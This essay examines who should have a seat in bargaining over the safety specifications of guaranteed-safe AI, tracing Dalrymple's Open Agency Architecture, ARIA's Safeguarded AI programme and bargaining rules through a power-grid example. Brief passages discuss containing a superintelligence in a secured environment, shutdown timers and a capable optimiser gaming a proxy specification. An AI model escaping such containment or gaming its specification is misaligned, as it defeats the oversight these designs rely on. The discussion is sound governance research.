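# Giving every human a seat in bargaining over guaranteed-safe AI

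## What is being bargained over, and between whom?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach in which people use an AI system only if a checkable argument shows that it meets a stated safety requirement within a stated model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a family of research agendas that had developed separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed the approach among its research directions.

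Somebody has to choose the requirement. David Dalrymple, one of the 2024 paper's two lead authors, suggested a method in his 2022 design, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The design led to the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British public research funder. In his method, people state their preferences, software calculates how well each candidate plan would serve each party, and a rule from bargaining theory picks the plan. The parties could be governments, companies, elected delegates or all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, though giving each person a separate seat is much more demanding.

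### The three parts, on a power grid

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) names balancing electricity grids as a possible early use. An AI controller for a grid might decide, hour by hour, which power stations run, when batteries charge and, in a shortage, which districts lose supply.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI acts. For the grid, it would include power stations, lines, batteries, weather and demand, and the rules for how they affect one another. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the requirement. People are hard to model because nobody can predict when each household will plug in its car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible human behaviours rather than a single forecast, and that the controller be required to cope with all of them.

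The safety specification is the formal statement of what must or must not happen, and with what probability. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Even for this short formula, somebody has to define harm (including whether a freezer of spoiled food counts), set the limit, and accept that anyone the old system would have harmed anyway isn't counted.

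The verifier is the procedure that checks whether a proposed policy meets the specification in the world model. A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation. If the check succeeds, the verifier can issue a certificate that a much simpler program can confirm. If it fails, a more cautious backup policy takes over.

The certificate is only as reliable as the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that decides once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year. Its guaranteed probability of meeting the specification for a year is about 99.1 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 42 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand.

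### What a proof leaves open

All of this concerns whether the controller meets the specification. The verifier has no information about whether the specification is a good one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The paper's benchmark includes 182 defective pairings of a requirement with a specification in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and all of them pass verification. These pairs come from an older collection whose design required them to pass, so they show that the failure is possible but are little evidence of how common it is.

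Suppose the specification for a power grid limits only the total hours of lost supply across a region. A controller could meet that limit while always cutting off the same district. Total hours lost are a reasonable proxy for hardship as long as cuts fall more or less at random, but they stop being one when a capable optimiser targets them. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law.

The engineer who wrote that specification may have made a mistake, and software can catch some mistakes. Amster and colleagues had one language model translate specifications back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. Averaged over faithful and defective cases, the method classified 88 to 93 per cent correctly, depending on the formal language. But the engineer may have meant exactly what the specification states. In that case, this check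 would find nothing wrong, though the people in the unlucky district would object.

Dalrymple lists as one of the programme's substantial risks that a method for certifying AI against arbitrary specifications will work just as well for specifications over which the affected stakeholders had too little influence. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not rule this out. It requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should "ideally" determine, but does not specify who deliberates or how the deliberation ends if people still disagree. Bargaining theory offers one way to reach a decision despite such disagreement.

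### Two people, three policies

Ana and Ben live in different districts on the same grid, which will run short of electricity on some winter evenings. Three policies have passed the verifier. The table shows illustrative utilities for each person, which measure how much that person prefers one outcome to another.

| What happens in a shortage | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement: cuts anywhere, without warning | 2 | 2 | 4 |
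| Ben's district loses power first | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Cuts rotate, with a day's notice | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana's district loses power first, at night only | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The three policies are the available outcomes. The first row is the baseline, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Social contract theorists use the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is called the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory.

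A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off than the baseline, judged by their own preferences, and makes at least one person better off. Rotation and the night cuts both qualify. Cutting Ben's district first does not, because Ben would fall from 2 to 1 and has no reason to sign. That leaves two acceptable deals, but Ana does better under rotation and Ben does better under the night cuts, so they disagree about which to choose. In his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash studied this situation, in which two people can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and gave a formula for choosing.

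The parties can also agree on a lottery. A coin toss between "Ben first" and "Ana at night" is worth 6.5 to Ana and 3.5 to Ben on average. Both averages are above the baseline, although Ben would reject one of the two options if it were offered alone.

Majority voting would treat Ben differently. Suppose Ana's neighbour Cleo joins, with the same utilities as Ana. The policy that cuts Ben's district first now wins by two votes to one, however much Ben loses and even though he would rather have had no agreement at all. The winner can also depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

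Adding up utilities accounts for strength of preference, but here it picks the same policy as the vote, since that policy has the largest total, 11. The total is also meaningful only if a unit of Ana's utility equals a unit of Ben's, which nothing here ensures. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change Ben's preferences, but it gives the night cuts the largest total, with 63 against 55 for rotation and 20 for cutting Ben off first. The test against the baseline gives the same answer on either scale, because it compares Ben's utilities only with each other.

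This protection depends heavily on where people start. If Ana's district already controlled the switches, the no-agreement row might be 8 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Cutting Ben's district first, which gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, would then be the only Pareto improvement among the three policies. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay on cooperation between people and AI systems, Ammann concedes that gains from trade typically follow what each party already owned, but replies that this may be tolerable if everyone's resources grow fast enough. For example, if all holdings double every year, a person with half as much as another is only a year behind. This reply doesn't help Ben, who stays at 1, because it applies only to people who share in the growth.

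### Who could the parties be?

Ana and Ben bargained for themselves. A bargain over a powerful AI would have to say who its stakeholders are, meaning anyone whose preferences it takes into account. Kolly and Segerie explain the 2022 design in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. They found no settled answer and asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations or people from the future. They also asked who would speak for each, how much weight each would carry, and how to measure each one's gains and losses.

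States are the familiar choice of bargaining parties. There are only about two hundred of them, they employ negotiators, and they can often enforce what they sign. Organisations such as AI companies or churches could bargain alongside them, though one person may belong to several and another to none. Conitzer and colleagues start from the whole population that an AI system will affect. Where asking everyone isn't feasible, they suggest a representative sample like those used for citizens' assemblies, elected representatives, or a scheme in which people delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. Another option is to give each person a separate seat.

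These arrangements differ in where disagreements get settled. Ammann separates deliberation, in which one party works out what it wants, from bargaining, in which parties with different wishes look for terms. A party may be a single person, a company's shareholders or a nation's citizens. When a nation is the party, its internal disagreements are part of deliberation, so the bargain's safeguards don't cover them. If Ana, Cleo and Ben live in a region that sets its position by majority vote, the region enters talks with its neighbor using Ana's utilities. A deal that cuts Ben's district first then counts as a gain for the region, 10 against a baseline of 2, and the Pareto test shows no loser.

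Direct representation, in which each person enters the bargain as a separate party with their own preferences, would close that gap. It requires that Ben's utilities and baseline appear in the calculation as his own. Eight billion people would not have to negotiate in person, because each could have an AI delegate, meaning an AI system that states preferences or negotiates for one person. Small children would need other people to represent them, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. Direct representation leaves open whether every party carries equal weight.

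The idea has roots in social contract theory. The philosopher David Gauthier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, held that a theory of morals is useful only if it can show that each individual's reason endorses the duties it recommends. This only partly supports direct representation, because a person can have good reason to accept a rule without having helped make it.

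### Benefit, consultation and a seat

The claim that everyone should benefit from a powerful AI is different from the claim that everyone should have a seat in the bargain over it. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) makes the first claim, calling for plans as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". That claim is about results, and a benevolent and very well-informed planner could deliver them without consulting anyone.

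The claim that everyone should be consulted falls between the claim that everyone should benefit and the claim that everyone should have a seat. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) lists as a key claim that "the will of humanity can be sensed and used for alignment", and Dalrymple's list includes a proposal to accept specifications "from all stakeholders". Consultation gives decision-makers information, but even when it is thorough, the people consulted may have no power over the decision. A grid operator could survey every household, read Ben's answer carefully, and still cut power to his district first.

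A party to the bargaining has some power over the outcome. If Ben is a party, his preferences act as a constraint, so a policy that puts him below the baseline is ruled out, however much Ana and Cleo would gain from it. Much of the published writing is compatible with making every human a party but doesn't call for it. Dalrymple and colleagues want "as many people as possible" to have a say in how AI is used. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on the standards that AI systems follow, but those stakeholders could be two hundred governments rather than every human.

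If it is enough that everyone benefits, experts can write the specification, and their main problem is to estimate other people's welfare correctly. If consulting everyone is enough, the experts also need a very good survey. Giving everyone a seat means turning the preferences of billions of people into utilities, computing a bargain among them, and accepting the risk that a few people could hold up the agreement. In return, Ben's protection no longer depends on whether the majority in the region cares about Ben's district.

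## Who gets a seat in the proposals as written?

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, published an early draft of the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. It was his first answer to a question he had asked in an earlier post, the "Neorealist Success Model", about what AI system could help people ethically end the present period of acute risk without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The architecture presupposes a coalition strong enough to carry the plan out, which he calls both the "founding coalition" and an "implementation-adequate coalition". He doesn't name its members, and he leaves open whether the software would bargain over the preferences of those members, of their citizens or of everyone.

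### From agenda to deployment

People take part in most stages of the design. In the first, an agenda-setting system helps "the human representatives" agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation, so the participants are already acting for others. On Ana and Ben's grid, if the representatives put only the price of electricity and the total hours of lost supply on the agenda, Ben would have no way to raise the question of how the cuts are divided between districts.

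AI services called modellers then draft the world model, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers search for events that the model allows but that would greatly surprise a human reader. A version-control system, which keeps a history of changes, records the stakeholders' verdicts on each piece of the model. It also records where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree, so the parties don't have to share one view of the facts before they bargain.

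Elicitors are AI services that help people state their wishes in the same formal language. Some look for loopholes by generating outcomes that satisfy everything a person has written down but that the person would probably hate. If Ben asked for no more than ten hours of cuts in a winter, an elicitor could show him all ten falling on the coldest night, and he would revise the request. A second record tracks preferences, because some need rewriting whenever the world model changes.

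A learning system next searches for policies that do well under various weightings of the preferences. A simulator tests these policies against pessimistic versions of events. The bargaining solver then "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. If necessary, it can draw lots using random numbers from a public source that anyone can check.

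A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. This condition alone gives each party little protection. All three policies for Ana and Ben's grid are Pareto-optimal, even the one that cuts off Ben's district first, since either alternative to it would leave Ana with less than 10. The baseline protects Ben, but Dalrymple's 2022 post doesn't specify one.

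In the last step, human stakeholders review reports on the proposed policy and on how the world would probably go without it. They then decide whether to deploy the policy, by a weighted majority vote or by some other rule that a weighted majority prefers. Dalrymple does not say what the weights would depend on.

The vote settles only whether the chosen policy goes ahead, so Ana and Cleo couldn't use it to replace rotating cuts with a policy that always cuts off Ben. The calculation is designed to protect each individual, but it could still fail Ben if the elicitor never learned that his mother depends on a ventilator at home. The solver would then count rotation as a gain for him when it is really a serious loss, and his only remedy would be a majority vote that Ana and Cleo can win.

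In the comments under the post, Dalrymple added two ideas that could extend the proposals to more people. One was that a specification could require that everyone keep access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. That would cover people who had no part in the bargain, but he offered it only as an example of what a specification might contain.

The other idea is to divide the labour in early trials on worlds much simpler than ours. Forecasters would model how actions lead to outcomes, and "a broader group of stakeholders" would state how much each outcome is worth to them. This is probably the easiest place to bring in very large numbers of people, because they don't need technical knowledge to say what they prefer. Ben, for example, can say that he would rather have a day's notice without knowing anything about transmission lines.

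The length of a policy also matters to anyone without a seat. Dalrymple wrote that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to "some number of decades". A person born in the second year of a thirty-year policy would be nearly thirty at the next bargain.

### The missing list of parties

In their April 2023 explanation of the design, Kolly and Segerie included the missing list among their main criticisms, under the heading "Political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, so they were objecting that Dalrymple had replaced a hard technical problem with a hard political one.

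The solver can't start until someone decides who the parties are and how much each one counts, and different decisions produce different bargains from the same population. If the parties are states with one equal seat each, a citizen of a state with ten thousand people has a hundred thousand times the share of a citizen of a state with a billion. Weighting the states by population removes that gap but doesn't help Ben, whose government may still bargain using Ana's utilities. If the parties are religions, people without one need another way to be represented. If future generations count, someone alive now has to guess what they will want.

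How much the list matters depends on what the parties would negotiate about. In Kolly and Segerie's account, most of the wishes would be limits, such as not raising people's probability of dying and not hurting them physically. But some would describe the "pivotal process", an intervention large enough to end the period of acute risk. Their two examples are "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot. The limits could plausibly get near-universal support, but eight billion people seem much less likely to be indifferent between the nanobots and the chatbot, or content that a few governments had picked one for them.

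Kolly and Segerie expected stakeholders' wishes to conflict most of the time. They hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that adversarial testing would catch harmful demands, but they were unsure how robust the arrangement would be.

Dalrymple wrote much of the annex to their post, including an answer on governance. He argued there that decision-makers would find it easier to stop racing each other and join a coalition if they could see how it would govern the result "in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo". "Everyone" here refers to those who would benefit, while the argument is addressed to the decision-makers. He noted that it works only if they believe that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe.

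He then cautioned that the approach requires "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. If some stakeholders have high bargaining power, others presumably have less, so he was not assuming equal weights. In both of his examples, a few people act for many. An assembly of a hundred citizens drawn by lot might represent Ben's district fairly, but Ben's own utilities would enter the calculation only if he were among the hundred.

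The timetable in the annex has no separate stage for the public. Academic projects would come first, in 2023, followed by projects inside AI companies. In late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, the leading companies would formally commit to investing more in the architecture. An international consortium to build it would follow by 2029.

Dalrymple wanted the bargaining mechanism worked out in time for the companies' commitment. He compared it to the "S-process", which some philanthropic funders use to combine several evaluators' judgements into one set of grants. That is a reasonable model for a handful of well-informed parties, but a rule built for a dozen may need heavy changes before it can serve billions. Dalrymple's timing also means that researchers and companies would have designed the mechanism before most governments had joined.

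### Citizens and stakeholders

Dalrymple came closest to direct representation in August 2023, in problem 13 of *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. It describes an ethical obligation to propose pivotal processes that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for ...". He wanted each proposal to pass this test both in the citizens' own judgment and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective".

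The first of these depends on what each person prefers, and the second on how well people's lives go, whatever they think about it. An outside expert could in principle assess the second. The two can differ, since Ben might accept more power cuts in return for cheaper electricity even though a doctor would say the cold is bad for him. The words "as close as possible" also allow for a proposal under which some citizens lose.

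He proposes to "accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders" and search for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over a baseline. His baseline is the random dictator policy, under which one party, drawn by lot, decides.

The obligation concerns citizens, but the solution concerns stakeholders. Dalrymple gave a practical reason for the obligation, which is that stakeholders need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals. His examples of stakeholders are engineers and governments. Problem 13 could therefore be read in two ways. Engineers and governments may supply the specifications, while citizens are the people the resulting bargain must not harm. Or every citizen may also be a stakeholder who supplies a specification.

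The lottery partly supports the wider reading. If every party is equally likely to be drawn, no party is a "high-bargaining-power stakeholder", so Dalrymple may have moved towards equal seats between April and August. But a lottery can be equal among any set of parties, whether governments, each with about one chance in two hundred, or humans, each with about one in eight billion.

An exchange in the comments weakly supports the same conclusion. A critic of the random dictator assumed that billions of humans would be negotiating and warned that a few fanatics could then dominate the outcome. Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. He did not dispute that billions would be negotiating, but he may simply have thought the worry about fanatics was more urgent.

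Problem 3 on the same list supports the narrower reading. In it, Dalrymple called for international negotiation and agreement on what a pivotal process should aim for, though not for a world government. People usually talk this way about treaties, which states sign.

Problem 9, "Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence values handshake", seems at first to rule out any human seat. A values handshake is a hypothetical deal in which superintelligent AI systems with different goals agree to pursue a compromise between those goals instead of fighting. The deal works only if each side has something the other wants or fears and can check that the other will keep its promises. People would have little that a far more capable AI system wants or fears, and they would find it hard to check whether it would keep its word.

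Dalrymple proposes avoiding the deal. People would keep the superintelligent system in a tightly secured computing environment. They would take out only plans for bounded tasks over limited periods that verifiably meet safety criteria, including not violating "the natural boundaries of humans". According to Dalrymple, this could work even if no AI system ever valued human beings as ends in themselves.

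Problems 9 and 13 are consistent because they concern different bargains. In problem 9, the other side is a superintelligence. In problem 13, people bargain with one another over what the AI may do, and the AI is not a party. The table of utilities for Ana and Ben's grid has no column for the controller, which receives nothing in exchange for its cooperation.

In the comments, Dalrymple explained that all arguments about values take place before or during the drafting of the specification, with help only from AI assistants that are not smarter than humans. The superintelligence comes in afterwards, and the only argument people would accept from it is a proof that a policy meets the specification.

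A seat in the bargaining therefore helps people only if the superintelligence stays in its box and nobody uses it without these restrictions. Otherwise, people would be back in the position that problem 9 describes, however fairly they had bargained among themselves. Dalrymple thought the whole architecture had only about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

Another safeguard on the list is a shutdown timer, which would let "human stakeholders" change course periodically when a policy expires. This would at least give people left out of one bargain a date to ask for a place in the next. Kolly and Segerie mention a week as a possible period for the top-level policy, much shorter than the decades in the 2022 post. A weekly bargain would give excluded people frequent chances to join, but every party would have to consent again each week.

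### From a blog post to a public programme

ARIA adopted a version of the plan in 2024. Dalrymple's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme included a part called sociotechnical integration. Its teams would develop ways for "diverse groups of stakeholders" to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications. They would also suggest quantitative bargaining solutions and develop processes for deciding whether to go ahead with each deployment, release or publication.

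These match the elicitation, solver and review of the 2022 design fairly closely. The description of the parties is no more precise than before, since a diverse group could be twelve people or eight billion. The 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and others leaves the same gap.

The thesis is more specific about who must agree before anyone builds such a system. An appendix models the world as a game between two "strategic players", each choosing between AI with quantitative safety guarantees and mainstream AI. Dalrymple argued that if the safe route takes less than about fifteen years and yields more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way, the game can become a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

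In the model, Dalrymple assumed that because a safe design would be "multilateralist", the player who loses the race to build one would still get at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. The gains are split almost equally, but only between two players who are both able to compete. The model does not cover how much of either player's share would reach the people living under that player.

The programme's own plans also relied on trustees. Dalrymple intended to fund one institution to do the machine-learning work, and he wanted a "diverse board" to govern what it published and released. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity and society substantially exceed the risks. Such a board might serve people like Ben very well, but it would have no obligation to treat a loss to Ben as a reason to stop if the overall expected benefits still substantially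 exceeded the risks.

In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme invited proposals for the sociotechnical work. It offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of its £59 million, to two to six teams for up to eighteen months. The stated goal was AI developed and deployed "in service of humanity at large", with "public, representative input".

Under the heading of quantitative bargaining solutions, ARIA asked how best to handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It wanted methods for combining conflicting specifications into one score for a whole course of events, or for finding, in a reasonable number of attempts, the policy that a bargaining solution recommends.

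Other topics in the call show how ARIA understood the public's role. One was how to elicit "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents occur that kill at least a given number of people. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use such curves to decide which risks are acceptable. The public could help draw one by comparing, for example, one accident that kills a thousand people with a hundred accidents that kill ten each. The result would still be a single curve for the whole society, with no separate record of which risks Ben had refused.

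As a further topic, ARIA asked how to share the gains from automation justly and how to offset losses such as unemployment, and it suggested insurance for particular occupations as one approach. A team could have answered both questions fully without addressing who bargains.

Dalrymple's programme funded six teams, the most the call allowed. Two of their projects bear directly on whose preferences count. Markus Brill leads "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society, which could affect how a solver describes what people want. The remaining projects concern AI that follows the law, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and verifying an AI system's safety while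 protecting privacy.

### A veto for groups

Brill's project has produced a detailed proposal for combining preferences. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given what each individual thinks of them. One of their examples is the operator of an autonomous energy grid, who must decide which actions the system may take without human approval.

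In Dong and colleagues' model, each voter gives a utility for every option and states which options she finds acceptable. The output is a list of permitted options, which may be any length, or empty. Someone else chooses from the list later. The model therefore covers a stage before the bargain, in which a society rules out what it will not tolerate.

They give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The second matters most for Ben. To protect minorities they adapt the veto core, a concept that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

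- Nobody in the group finds the option acceptable.
- The share of all options that every member of the group strictly prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n, where s is the size of the group and n is the number of voters.

A larger group can therefore block more options. Ana, Ben and Cleo have four options, the three policies and the existing arrangement. Ben's least favourite is the policy that cuts off his district first, so he prefers three of the four options to it, or 75 per cent. He is one voter in three, so his threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. Since 75 per cent is above that threshold, he can block the policy alone if he also finds it unacceptable.

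If two more neighbours join and agree with Ana, Ben becomes one voter in five, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and the 75 per cent of options he prefers to the policy is no longer enough to block it. Ben's power to block also depends on which options are listed. If the list held only the three policies, he would prefer two of the three, which equals the original threshold but does not exceed it, so he could not have blocked the policy even among three voters.

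When all of humanity votes, this rule gives minorities real power but individuals almost none. If the list has a hundred options, a group with more than 1 per cent of the voters, or 80 million people out of eight billion, can block the option its members agree is worst. For one person to block an option alone, the list would need more than eight billion options.

The Pareto test is stricter because it lets any single party rule out a policy that leaves it below the baseline. Dong and colleagues don't go that far because Moulin showed that if groups have more blocking power than their share of the voters, their vetoes can together rule out every option. Under the Pareto test, the parties can always fall back on the baseline, but they may end up there very often if eight billion people each hold a veto.

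The paper's preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, makes a group's blocking power depend on how many voters approve of the option it wants to block. This is a compromise between protecting minorities and following majorities. Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets, which include political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, rules that lacked a protection in theory also violated it in practice. This is good evidence that the protections make a difference to real decisions. The comparison used existing data, so it did not test whether anyone could collect such preferences from a whole population.

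Each voter's preferences enter the calculation separately, so this is the closest ARIA-funded work has come to direct representation. But Dong and colleagues define the voters only as a set of n people. They hold that a decision's legitimacy depends on how well it respects the input of the people it affects, and they leave it to whoever applies the rule to identify those people.

A related paper shows that defining "stakeholder" very broadly does not settle this. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) deliberately count everyone an AI system affects. They see a role for collective decisions throughout development, starting with whether to build the system at all. By contrast, the representatives in Dalrymple's 2022 design start with which outcomes to negotiate about, and stakeholders get a clear chance to refuse only at the final review.

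Yet Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not specified exactly who the stakeholders are, because the answer depends on the setting. They accept that advocacy groups or regulators may stand in for the public, and that the weights of different groups may need to change between stages. They suggest settling these questions democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the council, but every democracy has had to start from some such decision, and a council would at least make it in public.

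### After the change of direction

ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says this was because the most advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had intended to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, but ARIA cancelled the award and put the money into a broader set of verification tools.

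The cancellation did not affect the six sociotechnical projects, but it removed an organisation that might have used their results. In the 2024 call, ARIA had suggested that this organisation could write the teams' decision-making procedures into its bylaws and use their mathematical theories as targets for training its verification systems. Other AI developers could still adopt such procedures voluntarily, but ARIA could have made them a condition of the £18 million.

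In the same period, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives for the tooling part of the programme, which includes the sociotechnical teams, would stay the same.

Ammann published a second thesis in May 2026 to replace Dalrymple's. It keeps the work on preferences and adds that information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk may be partial or uncertain. It also keeps the phrases "diverse groups of stakeholders" and "quantitative bargaining solutions". But Ammann defines success differently, as specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

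"Affected publics" includes more than engineers and governments, and it means the specification has to be acceptable to ordinary people. But the standard is hypothetical, so a thorough survey could meet it without giving anyone the power to refuse. A public can also endorse a policy that some of its members reject, as Ana, Cleo and Ben's region would endorse cutting off Ben's district.

Ammann is more concrete about what should happen once a system is in use. She asks which institutions can sustain accountability and "contestability", meaning that people can challenge a decision and perhaps reverse it. This might help someone in Ben's position more than an initial survey, because he could object after the cuts had begun and he knew what they were like. It is still less than a seat, since the policy stays in force unless his challenge succeeds.

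The new thesis also changes the kind of bargain the programme would need. Ammann thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, and turns instead to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The negotiations in Dalrymple's 2023 list would have covered one plan for the whole world, while a verified firewall has far fewer interested parties, most of whom want roughly the same thing from it.

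Her list of possible later applications does include electricity dispatch, vaccine supply chains and medical triage. People would have a lot to bargain about in these systems, because serving one person sooner often means serving another later. Each system would need a separate bargain among the people it affects. For an electricity grid, direct representation would mean a seat for each of perhaps ten million people, which is a smaller task than seating all of humanity and a more useful first test.

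Neither thesis proposed giving everyone a seat, and the programme has since moved further from a single bargain for humanity. ARIA's *Funded projects* page now places Safeguarded AI in a research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". It still lists sociotechnical integration as part of the tooling work, but the funding it advertises as open is for cybersecurity. In 2024 ARIA expected to open a second sociotechnical call around late 2026, worth £1 million, to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. Those projects would again address benefit, by measuring how people fare once the systems exist.

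### Benefit, consultation or a seat

The texts differ in how far they support each of the three claims about everyone.

| Text | Everyone should benefit | Everyone should be consulted | Everyone should have a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad, 2022 design | Suggested, as a floor on living standards | Partly: "human stakeholders", some through representatives | No position |
| Kolly and Segerie, with Dalrymple's annex, 2023 | Yes, in the annex | Possibly, through assemblies or elected representatives | Raised as an open question |
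| *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, 2023 | Yes, as an ethical obligation | Yes, if every citizen is a stakeholder | Compatible, but not stated |
| Dalrymple, 2024 thesis, and the 2024 call | Yes, "humanity at large" | Through representative input | No |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Not their subject | Yes, for every voter in the model | Partly: each voter counts, but in a large population one person can rarely block an option alone |
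| Ammann, 2026 thesis | Yes, "broadly shared" | Yes, for "affected publics" | No |

The first claim has strong and consistent support. The second has nearly as consistent support, though usually with a small number of people allowed to speak for the rest. The best evidence for the third is problem 13, but it depends on reading "all stakeholders" as "all citizens", which Dalrymple did not write. In April 2023 he had asked for someone to say who the powerful stakeholders would be, and neither he nor ARIA has published an answer.

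An advocate of direct representation can fairly claim that the 2023 method could, in principle, include eight billion parties. The solver needs a utility for each party and the lottery needs a list of names, but neither limits the number of parties. The calculation might not be feasible for that many, though.

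## How would a bargain among eight billion people be calculated?

Existing computers could calculate a bargain among eight billion people if somebody had already listed the possible policies and predicted how each would affect every person. Listing the policies and making those predictions is much harder than calculating the bargain.

### Nash's formula

Dalrymple's 2023 list calls for a Nash bargaining solution. Write uᵢ for the utility that person i expects from a policy and dᵢ for the same person's baseline. The difference, uᵢ − dᵢ, is that person's gain. Among the policies that leave nobody below the baseline, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of everybody's gains:

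(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Ana and Ben both start from a baseline of 2. Rotating the cuts gives each of them 5, so the product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9. The night cuts give Ana 3 and Ben 6, for a product of 1 × 4 = 4. The policy that cuts Ben's district first is excluded because it would leave him below 2. Rotation is chosen because it has the highest product of the remaining policies.

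Multiplying people's gains favours balanced outcomes. Gains of 3 and 3 have the same total as gains of 1 and 5, but their product is 9 rather than 5. Doubling one person's gain while halving another's leaves the product unchanged.

If the parties allow lotteries, the solver averages each person's utility over the possible draws before it multiplies the gains. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses a formula of this form, with every baseline at zero. For Ana and Ben, the best lottery gives rotation a 92.5 per cent chance and the policy that cuts Ben's district first a 7.5 per cent chance, though Ben would have refused that policy outright. Ana's average rises to 5.375, Ben's falls to 4.7, and the product of their gains rises from 9 to 9.11.

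How much Ben should mind depends on how often the draw happens. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) compares averaging the outcomes before applying the fairness formula with applying the formula to each outcome before averaging. Averaging first suits a policy that runs many times, and applying the formula first suits one where a single run matters most. If the grid operator draws again for every shortage, Ben's district loses power first on about one evening in thirteen, which he could hardly distinguish from a slightly uneven rota. If a single draw fixes the policy for thirty years, Ben could lose power first for all thirty. Applying the formula first would rank plain rotation above this lottery. The 2022 design by davidad includes random draws but doesn't specify how often they would happen.

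### Why multiply the gains?

Nash derived the product from four conditions that a bargain should meet. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) state them for any number of parties in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. No alternative can be better for everyone. The result must stay the same if the parties swap names, or if one party's utility is measured in different units. Removing options that the parties weren't going to choose must not change their choice. Nash's formula is the only rule that meets all four conditions, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes.

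The condition about units matters most for a bargain among strangers. If all of Ben's utilities are multiplied by ten, his baseline becomes 20, rotation is worth 50 to him, and the night cuts are worth 60. The products of the gains become 90 and 40 instead of 9 and 4, so rotation still wins. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities also changes nothing, because his baseline rises by the same amount and his gains stay the same. Nobody has to decide whether a unit of Ben's utility equals a unit of Ana's, which would be hard for two people and probably hopeless for eight billion.

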